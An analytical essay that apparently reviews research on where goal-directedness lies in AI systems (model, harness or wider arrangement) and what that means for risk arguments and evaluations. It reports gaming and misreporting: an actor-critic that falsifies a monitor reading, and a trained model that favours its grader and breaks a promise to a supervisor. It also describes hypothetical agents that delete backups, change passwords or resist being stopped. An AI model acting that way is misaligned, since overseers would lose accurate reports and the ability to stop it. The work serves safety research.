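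The bare claim that something dangerous exists doesn't depend on whether we attribute goal-directedness to the model or to the whole arrangement it is part of. If an arrangement reliably destroys backups, the company loses its data whether the proposals come from a model or a coin flip. But most arguments about AI risk also make claims about the AI, such as that training may give it the wrong goals or that better models will be more dangerous. A goal-directedness score that would barely change if a coin replaced the model can't support these claims. An easy way to test a score is to swap the model for something random, keep everything else the same, and see how much the score changes.

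### One thing must satisfy every premise

A risk argument of the kind that Carlsmith makes needs more than goal-directedness. Roughly, the dangerous thing must be capable, goal-directed, wrongly aimed and hard to stop. If we write these properties as $C$, $G$, $W$ and $H$, the argument needs the first of the following claims, which doesn't follow from the second:

$$
\exists x\,\big(C(x)\wedge G(x)\wedge W(x)\wedge H(x)\big)
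$$

$$
\exists x\,C(x)\ \wedge\ \exists x\,G(x)\ \wedge\ \exists x\,W(x)\ \wedge\ \exists x\,H(x)
$$

The first claim is that one thing has all four properties, and the second is only that each property belongs to something. A town may have a skilled locksmith and a determined thief without having a thief who can pick locks. The some-boundary reply makes it easy to mistake the second claim for the first, because it lets us pick a convenient boundary for each premise. Someone might take capability from the model's exam results, goal-directedness from the model and its harness, bad aims from what the model writes in conversation, and difficulty of stopping from the company's commercial interest in keeping the service running. All four premises could then be true without any one thing being dangerous.

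The one-boundary requirement remedies this by requiring the same bounded thing to satisfy every premise. Bengio and colleagues hold that dangerous agency needs all three pillars. Their view supports the requirement, because intelligence in one system and affordances in an unconnected one would not make a dangerous agent.

Decomposed agency can meet the requirement even if no single component has all the properties, just as the locksmith and the thief together have both the skill and the determination to threaten the town. But we have to judge the whole on every premise, because what is true of a part may not be true of the whole. A capable model gives the arrangement little capability if the harness accepts only two commands. And if an arrangement depends on several parts, removing whichever is easiest to remove may be enough to stop it.

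The requirement applies equally to reassuring arguments. "The Predictor has no goals, so a system built on it is safe" changes the subject in the same way, because its premise is about the Predictor and its conclusion is about the system. Bengio and colleagues avoid this in their 2026 paper by limiting their claim to the Predictor, but a company would make the mistake if it cited their theorem as proof that its agent was safe.

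### Applying the requirement to a model with tools

Suppose someone argues that the company's language model, with its tools, is dangerous. The natural boundary for this argument goes around the model and the harness, including the checker, and leaves out the engineer and the server.

Capability then means what the model can do with these tools. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes how tool use changes the risk from false information to harmful actions. A model that wrongly classifies a folder as useless can delete it if it has tools, but can otherwise only give bad advice. The paper recommends letting the model propose actions while something outside it decides which to authorise. This limits the arrangement's capability without changing the model.

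The evidence of goal-directedness has to come from the same arrangement of model and harness. Together, they should keep bringing about an outcome that matters when the usual commands stop working. If the argument also blames the model, they should do clearly better than the same harness with coin flips in place of the model.

The arrangement is wrongly aimed if it pursues something that its owners don't want, and any part could be the cause. The model might have picked up a bad goal in training, or the person who wrote the harness's instructions might have asked for free space and forgotten to say that the backups must be kept. In the second case, the arrangement could delete every backup even though nothing is wrong with the model. If the model writes in conversation that it would hate to be switched off, that counts as a wrong aim of the arrangement only if the loop would act on it.

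The last premise is probably the hardest to establish for an arrangement this small. If the engineer ends the loop, the model's weights stay on a disk and do nothing. To be hard to stop, the model and harness would have to use their tools to keep the loop running, for instance by starting a copy on another machine or changing the engineer's password. An arrangement with a few repair commands can't do either, but one with broad access to the company's network might.

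Someone could reply that the engineer won't end the loop because the company depends on it. That may be true, but then the company is part of what is hard to stop. A defender of the risk argument would have to show that the company and its AI together are capable, goal-directed and wrongly aimed, which would bring the argument closer to the worry of Kulveit and colleagues about economies and states that no longer need people. The defender would also have to identify someone else for the system to resist, because a boundary around the whole company includes the engineer.

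## What stays the same when the boundary moves

Another reply to the sceptic is that risk arguments don't need goal-directedness to be a real property of AI systems, so we don't have to choose a boundary. Risk concerns what happens to people and the things they value, and moving the boundary doesn't change what happens. The company's server recovers with probability 0.936 whether we credit the model, the model and its checker, or the whole company. An insurer who covers the company against downtime needs that figure and can ignore the goal-directedness scores.

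To use this reply, we have to know which quantities, like the 0.936, stay the same under every boundary. Jiang's paper on reinforcement learning sorts many of that field's basic quantities by whether they change with the boundary.

### One problem, two descriptions

Jiang's opening example is a program that learns to play a video game. The game produces a high-resolution image, a routine shrinks it, and a neural network uses the smaller image to choose a move. We can treat the shrinking routine as part of the game or as part of the player, and the program runs identically either way.

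But much of the theory refers to the state, which is what the environment presents to the player. The state is the full screen if the shrinking routine belongs to the player, and the small image if it belongs to the game. Several full screens can shrink to the same small image, so the two descriptions have different states.

This affects the value function, which gives the total reward a policy can expect from each state onwards. Jiang illustrates the problem with two equally likely situations, A and B. The only action earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner's software can't tell A from B, and the only estimate it can represent is a reward of 0.5 in both.

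The learner does exactly the same thing under both descriptions. In the first, the state is A or B, with true values of 1 and 0. In the second, the difference between A and B is hidden inside the environment, so there is a single state, the reward is a coin flip, and the true value is 0.5.

The Bellman error, which measures how far a set of value estimates is from being consistent, also differs between the two descriptions. It compares each state's estimated value with the average sum of the reward that follows and the next state's estimated value. Here everything ends after one step, so the comparison is between 0.5 and the average reward. In the first description, the estimate is wrong by 0.5 in each state, so the mean squared error is 0.25. In the second, the error is zero.

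The difference carries over to what the theory can promise. A standard guarantee for this kind of learner is

$$
v\ \ge\ v^{*}-2\sqrt{C\,(\epsilon+\epsilon_{\text{approx}})}
$$

Here $v$ is the learned policy's average reward, and $v^{*}$ is the best possible average. $C$ reflects how well the training data cover the available actions, and equals 1 when only one action is available. $\epsilon$ is the error from imperfect fitting, which we can set to zero. $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the smallest mean squared gap between the true values and any estimate the software can represent.

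In the second description that gap is zero, so the theory guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5. In the first description the gap is 0.25, and the guarantee drops to 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5. This lower guarantee adds no information, since rewards are never below 0. The learner actually earns 0.5 on average, because it has only one action.

The optimal policy can also change. In a game adapted from another of Jiang's examples, the player ends up in one of two rooms, each with a red and a blue button. Red gives a reward of 1 in the first room, blue gives a reward of 1 in the second, and the other buttons give nothing. The player's earlier moves affect how likely the first room is, though it is always at least as likely as the second. A player who can see which room it is in can always get the reward, so its earlier moves don't matter. A player who can't see this should press red and use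 its earlier moves to make the first room as likely as possible. Recordings of perfect play by a player who can see the room could therefore be useless for training one who can't.

The expected return of a fixed policy from the usual distribution of starting states is the same under every boundary. Anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the total reward, without deciding what counts as part of the player and what counts as part of the game.

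The policy has to be fixed, because the best available policy depends on what the player can see. The starting distribution matters too. Suppose an analyst wants the expected return from one particular screen. She could restore the computer's entire memory from that moment, including its random number generator, so that the same moves always lead to the same result. Or she could restart the game and repeat the moves that led to the screen, but later chance events may then turn out differently. Each method returns the game to "the same state" under a different boundary, and the average reward from there can differ.

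### What carries over to goal-directedness

Jiang's point applies directly to the server's 0.936, which is an expected return of this kind. The reward is 1 if the server recovers and 0 if it doesn't, the model and checker behave in a fixed way, and each command is equally likely to be the right one.

The results of physical changes also stay the same wherever we draw the boundary. For example, the chance of recovery when a coin replaces the model is 0.875 under any boundary, because we can say which part to replace or remove without saying which parts belong to the agent.

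MEG combines boundary-invariant and boundary-dependent quantities. The expected utility that a system achieves stays the same when the boundary moves. But MacDermott and colleagues compare the system's behaviour with other policies, including a uniformly random one, and those policies depend on which variables are treated as decisions. The optimal policy also changes with the boundary, because the boundary determines what the agent could have done.

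The rest of the comparison is only an analogy. Jiang moves a step that processes the player's input, while moving the server's checker changes what counts as the agent's output. In reinforcement learning the reward is given, but someone measuring goal-directedness often has to guess the target.

Jiang also connects boundary-dependence to a limit on learning. Sutton and Barto had shown that even unlimited data can't reveal the Bellman error of a single function. Jiang finds this unsurprising, since the error depends on the boundary and ordinary data don't contain one. An analyst can still measure goal-directedness after naming the decision variables. MacDermott and colleagues note that the analyst can then estimate MEG by averaging over recorded runs, and that the estimate converges on the true score as the runs accumulate.

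Jiang repairs the faulty guarantee by changing its assumption. The usual theory assumes that the software can represent the correct value for every state. Jiang instead requires an estimate that is correct on average over the situations that the learner's possible policies would produce, along with a technical condition. Under both descriptions, the estimate of 0.5 meets this requirement and the new guarantee is 0.5. MEG seems hard to repair in the same way, because a version without decision variables would no longer compare a system's choices with the choices it could have made.

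### Optimisation without an agent

One could instead start from a concept that doesn't divide the agent from its environment. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from a much wider range of starting points, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances.

If a sealed chamber contains builders, materials and a blueprint, and someone gets in and knocks down a wall, the builders will put it back and the chamber will still end up with a house in it. But if someone nudges one of a set of moving billiard balls, they will probably all come to rest somewhere else, because nothing corrects for the nudge.

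Flint treats the builders, the materials and the site as one system. Some optimising systems divide naturally into a part that acts and a part it acts on, such as a robot and the vase it is moving. Others, such as trees, don't. A tree can grow back after someone cuts it down to the base of its trunk, but no single part of the tree is responsible for growing the rest.

Daniel Filan asked whether a person's liver is an optimiser for that person's income, since nobody can earn money without one. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and that the question about the liver need not have an answer. It is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. On this view, we may also be unable to say which part of the company's arrangement cleared the disk, even though the disk has free space.

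Kenton and colleagues call Flint's proposal insightful, but object that it doesn't specify which part of an optimising system is the agent and which part is its environment. Flint offers a related property, retargetability. A system is retargetable if a tiny physical change would make it head for a different target. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory could make it deliver the vase to another room, but no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different place in a valley. Kenton and colleagues doubt that retargetability can identify an agent's decisions, because changing almost any variable will change how likely the outcomes are.

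The server example supports them, but it also suggests that retargeting is useful. If we reverse the model, so that each proposal is wrong with probability 0.6, the server's chance of recovery falls from 0.936 to 0.784. If we instead reverse only the checker, so that it sends a wrong proposal whenever it has one, the chance falls to 0.216. Only the second change makes the server more likely to stay down than to recover. The test shows that the checker has more control over the outcome in this arrangement, though it doesn't identify an agent.

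Flint's definition still leaves the analyst to decide which configurations count as the target and how much of the world to include. The engineer's attempt to stop the clean-up is a disturbance that the system might withstand if she is outside the system, but part of the system's behavior if she is inside it.

The triviality problem also returns because, as *Defining optimization* points out, one could claim that any system was optimising for exactly the outcome it reached. Flint's definition excludes many such cases. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimising system because it doesn't bring back water that has escaped. A ball in a valley does count, though only weakly, because it will roll to the bottom from anywhere in the valley unless a barrier stops it. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers lets the system withstand many more disturbances,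 so Flint regards it as a stronger case of optimisation.

### The risk argument in terms of outcomes

We can now restate the risk argument without mentioning agents or goals:

1. People will build arrangements of AI, other machines and institutions that tend towards a small set of outcomes from a wide range of starting points.
2. In some of these arrangements, those outcomes include people permanently losing power.
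3. The arrangements will continue to tend towards those outcomes when people try to correct or stop them.

None of this version's claims depends on where we draw the agent's boundary, so the sceptical argument about boundaries doesn't affect it. This version can also cover the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

However, the restatement gives us less reason to believe its third claim, that the arrangement withstands interference. Carlsmith derives resistance to interference from planning, whereas in the restated argument it is only an assumption, which someone would have to test or support with another argument. Flint's example relies on the same kind of reasoning as Carlsmith's. We expect the robot to lift the ball over an unfamiliar barrier because we have been told that the robot is intelligent and has the goal of getting the ball to the bottom.

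The restatement also groups AI with very different dangers. In a review posted with Flint's essay, the reviewer objects that pandemics and runaway global warming would count as optimisation too, although they need quite different remedies from AI. The reviewer thinks the missing element is learning, which lets an agent steer many possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in.

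This is a good objection to using Flint's definition as a full account of what makes AI dangerous, but less of a problem for the narrower claim that a danger exists. An epidemic can be just as deadly even though bacteria don't learn as an agent does. Reducing a risk, however, requires knowing more than how bad the outcome is. The company can't tell from the 0.936 alone whether to retrain the model, rewrite the harness or change the permissions.

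### The actor and the critic

Someone who cares only about outcomes still has to predict them. One way is to draw a causal diagram and work out what each agent in it has an incentive to influence. If the boundary is in the wrong place, the diagram can leave out a danger.

*Discovering Agents* gives the example of an actor and a critic. The actor's action $A$ affects the state of the world $S$, which determines the reward $R$. Let $Y$ be the critic's estimate of the reward for the chosen action. The actor's utility is $Y$, so it takes the action with the highest estimate. The critic's utility is $-(R-Y)^2$, which is highest when its estimate equals the reward.

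Suppose the actor can either free disk space, for a reward of 1, or falsify the disk monitor's reading, for a reward of 2. A well-trained critic estimates these rewards correctly, so the actor falsifies the reading. If the company swaps the two rewards and retrains both components, the estimates swap too, and the actor frees disk space. The critic never acts, and the actor's utility doesn't include the real reward, but together they select the action with the highest reward.

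Kenton and colleagues reject the description in which the critic is the agent and the actor is part of its environment, although it seems reasonable because the actor only follows the critic's estimates. The standard analysis looks for variables on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its utility, because the agent could use those variables to increase its utility. In this diagram, the path from the critic's estimates to its accuracy doesn't pass through the state or the reward. The analysis therefore implies that the system isn't trying to influence either of them, and an analyst who relied on it would have no reason to expect a falsified reading.

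In the coarser, single-agent diagram, which leaves out the estimates, the path runs from the action through the state to the reward, and the analysis correctly finds an incentive to influence both the state and the reward. Kenton and colleagues discuss the example because the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had cited the misleading diagram as a reason to distrust this kind of analysis. The standard analysis handles only one agent, so it doesn't apply to their own two-agent description. They say a multi-agent version would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic.

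A diagram can also mislead by leaving out where a component came from. In 2021, Everitt and others proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. This was supposed to remove the recommender's incentive to push people towards more extreme opinions, which make their clicks easier to predict. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on how developers obtain the model of the user. If developers train it on past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations will change its predictions and therefore what the recommender shows. The recommender would then be adapting to its own influence on people, which Kenton and colleagues treat as a sign that the influence is goal-directed. The original diagram looks the same whether or not the developers used past clicks.

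The company can check a diagram against what happens. The number of false disk readings is the same wherever the boundary is drawn, so if there are many, the diagram that gave no reason to expect any was misleading. But by then the harm may already have happened, which is why people want forecasts.

### Predicting new arrangements

Redrawing the boundary leaves outcomes unchanged only for a fixed arrangement. Forecasts of AI risk mostly concern arrangements that nobody has run yet, such as the same model with better tools, broader permissions or no engineer on call. We can't use the 0.936 to predict what will happen in any of them.

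The table compares three arrangements that restore the server about equally often. The last column gives the chance of recovery if we move whatever makes the proposals into a new harness that runs the first proposal.

| Source of proposals | Present harness | Recovery now | Recovery in the new harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, right 60% of the time | Three proposals and a checker | 0.936 | 0.6 |
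| Fair coin | Four tosses and a checker | 0.9375 | 0.5 |
| Stronger model, right 93.6% of the time | Runs the first proposal | 0.936 | 0.936 |

An insurer could charge nearly the same premium for all three as they stand. But if the company plans to change the harness, the insurer has to know what each part contributes. The analyst then has to draw a boundary again, around whatever will move to the new arrangement, and find out how that part behaves.

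The table assumes that the part will behave as it did before. This is often a safe assumption in physics. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, countries differ in how high their land is, but altitude affects temperature in the same way everywhere. Methods for learning about causes often rely on this kind of stability. Kenton and colleagues point out that it fails for an agent's decision rule, since by their definition an agent changes its behaviour when its actions start to have different consequences. This makes it less safe to assume that such a component will behave the same way in a new arrangement. A language model that reads in its instructions that a checker will test every command might propose riskier ones, and its accuracy might differ from 60% once the checker is gone.

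Tests of robustness have a similar limit. Flint notes that every basin of attraction has an edge. A self-driving car may still reach its destination after someone moves it to another street, but not after someone alters critical parts of its memory. A company that has tested its arrangement against ten kinds of interference knows how the arrangement responds to those ten. To predict how it would respond to an eleventh, or how the same model would respond in another harness, the company has to know which tendencies come from the model and which from the software around it.

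## Does the directedness lie in the model or in its harness?

The direct way to find out is to run one model in several harnesses and several models in one harness. Researchers have done a lot of this with coding agents, but they have nearly always measured how often the agents succeed rather than what the agents are aiming at.

### Swapping the harness

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code, with a loop, one tool for running commands and a list of past messages. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard test in which agents have to fix 500 real problems from open-source software projects, developers reported scores of at least 74% for Mini-SWE-Agent, 77.6% for the much larger OpenHands and 72.7% for Anthropic's Claude Code. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that a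 more sophisticated loop doesn't predict a better score, and that most of the extra code serves other purposes, such as safety and the user interface. But the agents ran on different models at different times, so the scores don't show how much the model and the harness each contributed, which is why the study leaves them out of its main comparison.

The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) allows a cleaner comparison because it lists scores for many models in the same minimal harness. These rise from 52.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 82.6% for GPT-5.5. A harness with editing tools raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score to 63.2%, a gain of about ten points. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored only two points higher in its developer's own harness than in the minimal one. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark built on the software that runs AI models for customers, found no gain. GPT-5.6 Sol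 and Claude Opus 5 each solved 75.5% of its 53 tasks in the minimal harness, but 73.6% and 69.8% respectively in their developers' own harnesses.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, tested which parts of a harness matter. They kept OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fixed and started with a harness that could only run shell commands. Other AI agents revised this harness over ten rounds, using its results on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks in a command-line terminal. The researchers then put each revised part into the original harness by itself.

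| Harness | Tasks solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original, shell commands only | 69.7% | |
| Original with revised memory | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| Original with revised tools | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| Original with revised middleware | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| Original with revised system prompt | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| All revisions together | 77.0% | +7.3 |

The memory contained twelve lessons from earlier runs. The middleware, code that runs between the model's steps, made the agent check its work before finishing. The separate gains from the three helpful parts add up to 11.1 points, more than all the revisions gained together. Lin and colleagues explain that several parts push the agent towards the same final check, so when the parts are combined, the agent wastes steps repeating it.

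These effects are small. Each task is worth 1.1 points, so the middleware's gain amounts to two tasks. The researchers also chose the best of the ten rounds using the same 89 tasks, which probably inflates the result. Without further revisions, the new harness raised the score on SWE-bench Verified only from 75.2% to 75.6%.

Changing the model made a bigger difference. In the revised harness, GPT-5.4 solved 77.0% of the terminal tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash 61.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 41.6%. The size of this difference depends on which models are compared, and Flash-Lite is a small, cheap one.

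The harness does matter. Without one, every model would score zero, because it couldn't edit a file. An unsuitable harness can also hide most of what a model can do. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini solved 54% of 50 SWE-bench problems in a harness made for software work, but only 6% in a general-purpose one. A model seems to need a workable harness, and once it has one, further improvements usually add a few points on these benchmarks.

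Whether a loop is workable depends partly on the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, combined four models with four harnesses on up to six benchmarks. Including some additional systems and conditions, they collected 52,168 runs. One of their measures is the percentage of runs that end normally and deliver something that can be scored, whether or not it is right. They compare each pairing's percentage $v_{m,h}$ with what one would expect from adding up the separate effects of model $m$ and harness $h$:

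$$
\Delta_{m,h}=v_{m,h}-v_{m,\cdot}-v_{\cdot,h}+v_{\cdot,\cdot}
$$

A dot stands for an average over all models or all harnesses. Suppose a model averages 90%, a harness averages 80%, and the overall average is 75%. If their effects simply added, the pair would score 95% (90 + 80 − 75), so if it scores 85%, $\Delta$ is −10. If $\Delta$ were always zero, we could credit the model and the harness with fixed shares of the score. But Zhang and colleagues found that the deviations changed sign from one benchmark to another, and that the ranking of the harnesses depended on the model and the task. OpenCode, an open-source harness, came first overall in their study, but in the comparison by Lin and colleagues it solved 47.2% of the terminal tasks, far fewer than the harness that could only run shell commands.

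### What success rates leave out

An agent may succeed because the model is skilled or because the harness catches its mistakes, as the server's checker does even when the proposals come from coin flips. A success rate doesn't distinguish between these. Failures are ambiguous too. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent can end its run normally with the task unsolved, or can do the work and then crash. A crash halfway through a job may not show the lack of persistence that a clean stop would.

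The harness can also change how hard an agent appears to try. *Beyond the Model* (2026) describes a task in which agents had to rebuild calcurse, a calendar program. In the minimal harness, the agent tried out the original program only three times before it started writing, and its version passed 61.7% of the tests. In a fuller harness, it tried out the original 45 times. The harness supplied much of this thoroughness, but someone who saw only the two runs might attribute it to a more determined model.

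Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (August 2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, compared seven harnesses and five models on one task in an online code repository. The agent had to find a reported problem, apply a supplied correction on a separate branch, propose the change for merging and count the files in a folder. The researchers recorded whether the agents reached the result and how, and they inspected the repository instead of trusting the agent's account.

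Agents completed the task in 40 of 46 runs. A typical completed run used about 14,700 input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) in the harness that used the fewest and about 289,000 in the one that used the most, a factor of 20. For one small model, Qwen3.6-27B, the factor was 139. It completed the task with 17,416 tokens in one harness, and with 2.4 million tokens and 108 tool calls in another. Identical runs typically differed by a factor of only 1.5, so chance can't explain these gaps. The harness had a much larger effect on how agents did the task and how many tokens they used than on whether they completed it.

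In a companion experiment with 21 runs, the researchers gave agents a set of tools for working with the repository. Only six runs used just those tools. Others used ordinary shell commands, and four sent requests directly to the repository's web interface. Telling the agents to use the assigned tools made little difference, but removing the credentials that the other routes required worked better.

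We would expect agents that are steering towards an outcome to reach it by several routes. But habit could produce the same behaviour, since models have seen far more shell commands in training than descriptions of these newer tools. To tell steering from habit, a researcher would have to block the route an agent had started on and see whether it found another. Alier Forment and colleagues also used only one task, whose goal came from the prompt. They did not run every model in every harness, and they ran most of the commercial models only once in each setting.

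### Effort and ability

Everitt and colleagues used block-building tests to separate a model's effort from its ability. They estimated what the model could achieve by testing it on the parts of a job and simulating how well an agent with exactly those skills would do the whole job.

One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10% of the block's height. Averaging 16 readings would reduce the error to 2.5%. The researchers recorded the errors each model made when measuring was its only task. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors and chose the two blocks that looked tallest. All the models took fewer readings when measuring was one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements,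 and continued without taking them.

One of the three other jobs was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In another, the model also had to build those towers while the software replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. The last job combined everything. Each model did each job 30 times with three, four and five blocks. The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness on all four jobs, and that order mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept collapsing. Ability alone doesn't explain the order. GPT-4o, for example, was nearly perfect at building a tower to a given plan, but did no better than the others when it also had to make the plan.

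Everitt and colleagues think this consistency suggests that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model. They also found that Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with the encouragement, it didn't do as well as its abilities allowed.

The models all did the same jobs through the same software, so the experiment shows that the models themselves differ, but not that the differences would persist under a different harness. A harness that required ten readings per block would probably raise the lowest scores most, and the ranking might change considerably. The researchers leave more elaborate harnesses and other environments to future work. They also measured only how far a model pursued the goal in its prompt, so a model that took too few readings may have been pursuing something else, such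 as finishing quickly.

### A disposition from training

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for an aim that no prompt had assigned. Developers train models with a grader, an automated process that scores the models' outputs. A model may learn to do what it believes the grader rewards, which the researchers call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker behaves like a model that aims to do what the developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they want.

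The method changes what the model believes. The researchers generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite style. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. A model that follows the grader will switch styles between the two worlds. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses a given style $f$, the measure is

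$$
\Delta_f=\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader prefers } f)-\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader prefers the opposite}),\qquad \operatorname{logit} r=\ln\frac{r}{1-r}
$$

A positive value means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. The researchers needed the grader and users to disagree because documents about a single authority gave misleading results. A model trained on such documents tended to treat the other authorities as having the same preferences.

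The method was tested on three models, each trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, it identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it failed to show that the model trained to please users favored users over the grader.

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four stages of a single OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's preference for the grader grew as training went on. Its choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

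In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. On the scale above, the gap is about 4.2 for the late version and 0.7 for the early one.

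This is the best evidence here of an aim that comes from the model. The early and late versions faced the same tasks with the same tools and instructions, so the change must be in the weights. The preference also appeared in short Python problems that the model answers in a single turn, where there is hardly any harness to supply it.

The increase was clear on the short problems and in the test with the promise, but mixed on ordinary multi-step coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, and say a model might reason about graders while coding but not in conversation. Poor recall also limits the results, because in some settings the models seldom recalled the implanted beliefs. A small effect there could mean that the model failed to recall what the grader preferred, rather than that it wasn't seeking reward.

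### Looking inside the network

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues tested how GPT-OSS-20B finds its way through a grid and also looked for the goal inside the network. When a network processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded some of these just before the model started to reason, then trained a classifier to predict from them whether each square of the grid contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing.

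The classifier was correct about 70% of the time. It was most accurate on 11 by 11 grids, at 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear classifier. It usually marked the goal's square correctly but often marked neighbouring squares too, so the map it recovered was blurred. Even on the largest grids, its best guess was on average less than two squares from the goal.

The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. About 82.5% of them were the best available on the map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. Many of the mistakes may therefore have come from errors in the map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of the moves must have matched the map by luck, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good. The activations also contained traces of a plan. A second classifier predicted the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time,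 compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

But information can be present in a network without affecting what it does. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those it produced for a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Replacing activations in a single layer had no effect at the kind of position from which the map had been recovered with the classifier. The goal's location was also in the prompt, so finding it in the activations shows that the model keeps track of a goal it was given, not that it has a goal of its own.

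The model's behaviour gives a small hint that it brought a tendency of its own to the task. One version of the grid had a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from descriptions of games that keys lead to progress. The prompt may also have encouraged this by explaining the key symbol.

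Rajcic and Søgaard, by contrast, could not identify a network's task from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups, and neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance. They acknowledge that a different kind of classifier might have succeeded.

The two results are compatible. A network's weights are the numbers fixed by training, while its activations are what it computes from them for a particular input. Networks with very different weights can produce the same outputs. For example, multiplying an input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same answer as multiplying it by 6 and then by 1. Reordering the units in a hidden layer also changes the list of weights without affecting the output, and ten units can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders. A classifier that compares the weights of separately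 trained networks may therefore find no common pattern, even among networks that behave identically. The grid classifier's task was easier because it read the activations of only one network, which represents squares in much the same way from one grid to the next.

The failure to read a task from the weights also doesn't show that the small networks lacked a lasting disposition. Anyone could find out which task a network had learned by giving it some points and seeing how it sorted them.

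Neither experiment looked in the activations for an aim that training had produced. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic result that comes closer. Anthropic's researchers used classifiers to show that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes tasks that are easier to cheat on from those that are harder, and that this distinction grew during training. When they altered the activations to work against the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This intervention provides the causal evidence that the grid experiment lacked.

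### An aim that travels with the model

A model has an aim of its own if it pursues the same outcome across harnesses with different tools and instructions. Suppose the company's language model keeps deleting backups that nobody asked it to delete. The company could move it to a harness with different commands and no mention of disk space in the instructions. If the model still finds a way to delete backups there, and other models in the same two harnesses don't, the aim very probably comes from the model. If every model deletes backups in the old harness and none does in the new one, the old harness is the cause.

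Goals that people assign need a different test, because an obedient model changes its aim when its instructions change. The effort it puts into whatever people ask it to do can still carry over from one harness to another.

The table shows how much of this the experiments have tested.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What carried over | What they did not test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alier Forment and colleagues | Harness, model and tools | Most agents completed the assigned task | Aims that nobody assigned |
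| Everitt and colleagues | Model, job and encouragement | The rough order of the models | Other harnesses |
| Højmark and colleagues | Stage of training, task and beliefs about the grader | A preference for the grader, stronger on some tasks than others | The same task in several harnesses |
| Arghal and colleagues | Layout of the grid and useless objects | Pursuit of the assigned goal, with some attraction to keys | Other models and harnesses |

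These results make it hard to argue that all the directedness comes from the harness. Training changed what o3 did when the tasks and tools stayed the same, and some of that change appeared both with and without a multi-step loop. But none of the experiments tested whether a single unassigned aim persists across several harnesses when the tools and instructions also change. Researchers could test this with existing methods by putting the early and late versions of o3, with their implanted beliefs about the grader, into the four harnesses that Zhang and colleagues used, and checking whether the late version sides with the grader in all of them.

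## Which boundary a risk assessment should use

A company about to release a model has to decide what to test before researchers know which of the model's aims would persist in other harnesses. It could test the model alone, the model with the strongest harness an assessor can build, or the deployed system with its monitors and people. It could also test many instances (running copies) of the model together, or study the model along with the process that trained it. The choice of boundary determines what the company learns and who can act on it.

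| Boundary | Question it answers | Who can act on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | What does this network tend to do wherever people put it? | The developer, by retraining or withholding it |
| Model with the strongest harness an assessor can build | What could a skilled user get out of it? | The developer and regulators, before release |
| Deployed system | What will happen in this use, with these permissions and monitors? | The company that runs it and the regulator for its industry |
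| Many instances | What can they do together that one can't? | Whoever controls how many run and what connects them |
| Model with its training process | Will the next model have the same fault? | The developer's training team |

### What each boundary leaves out

The main reason to assess the model is that every customer gets the same weights, so if a model tends to delete backups, every company that buys it gets that tendency. But finding such a tendency requires tests in several harnesses. A result from a single harness shows only how the model behaves in that harness, even if the assessor publishes it under the model's name alone.

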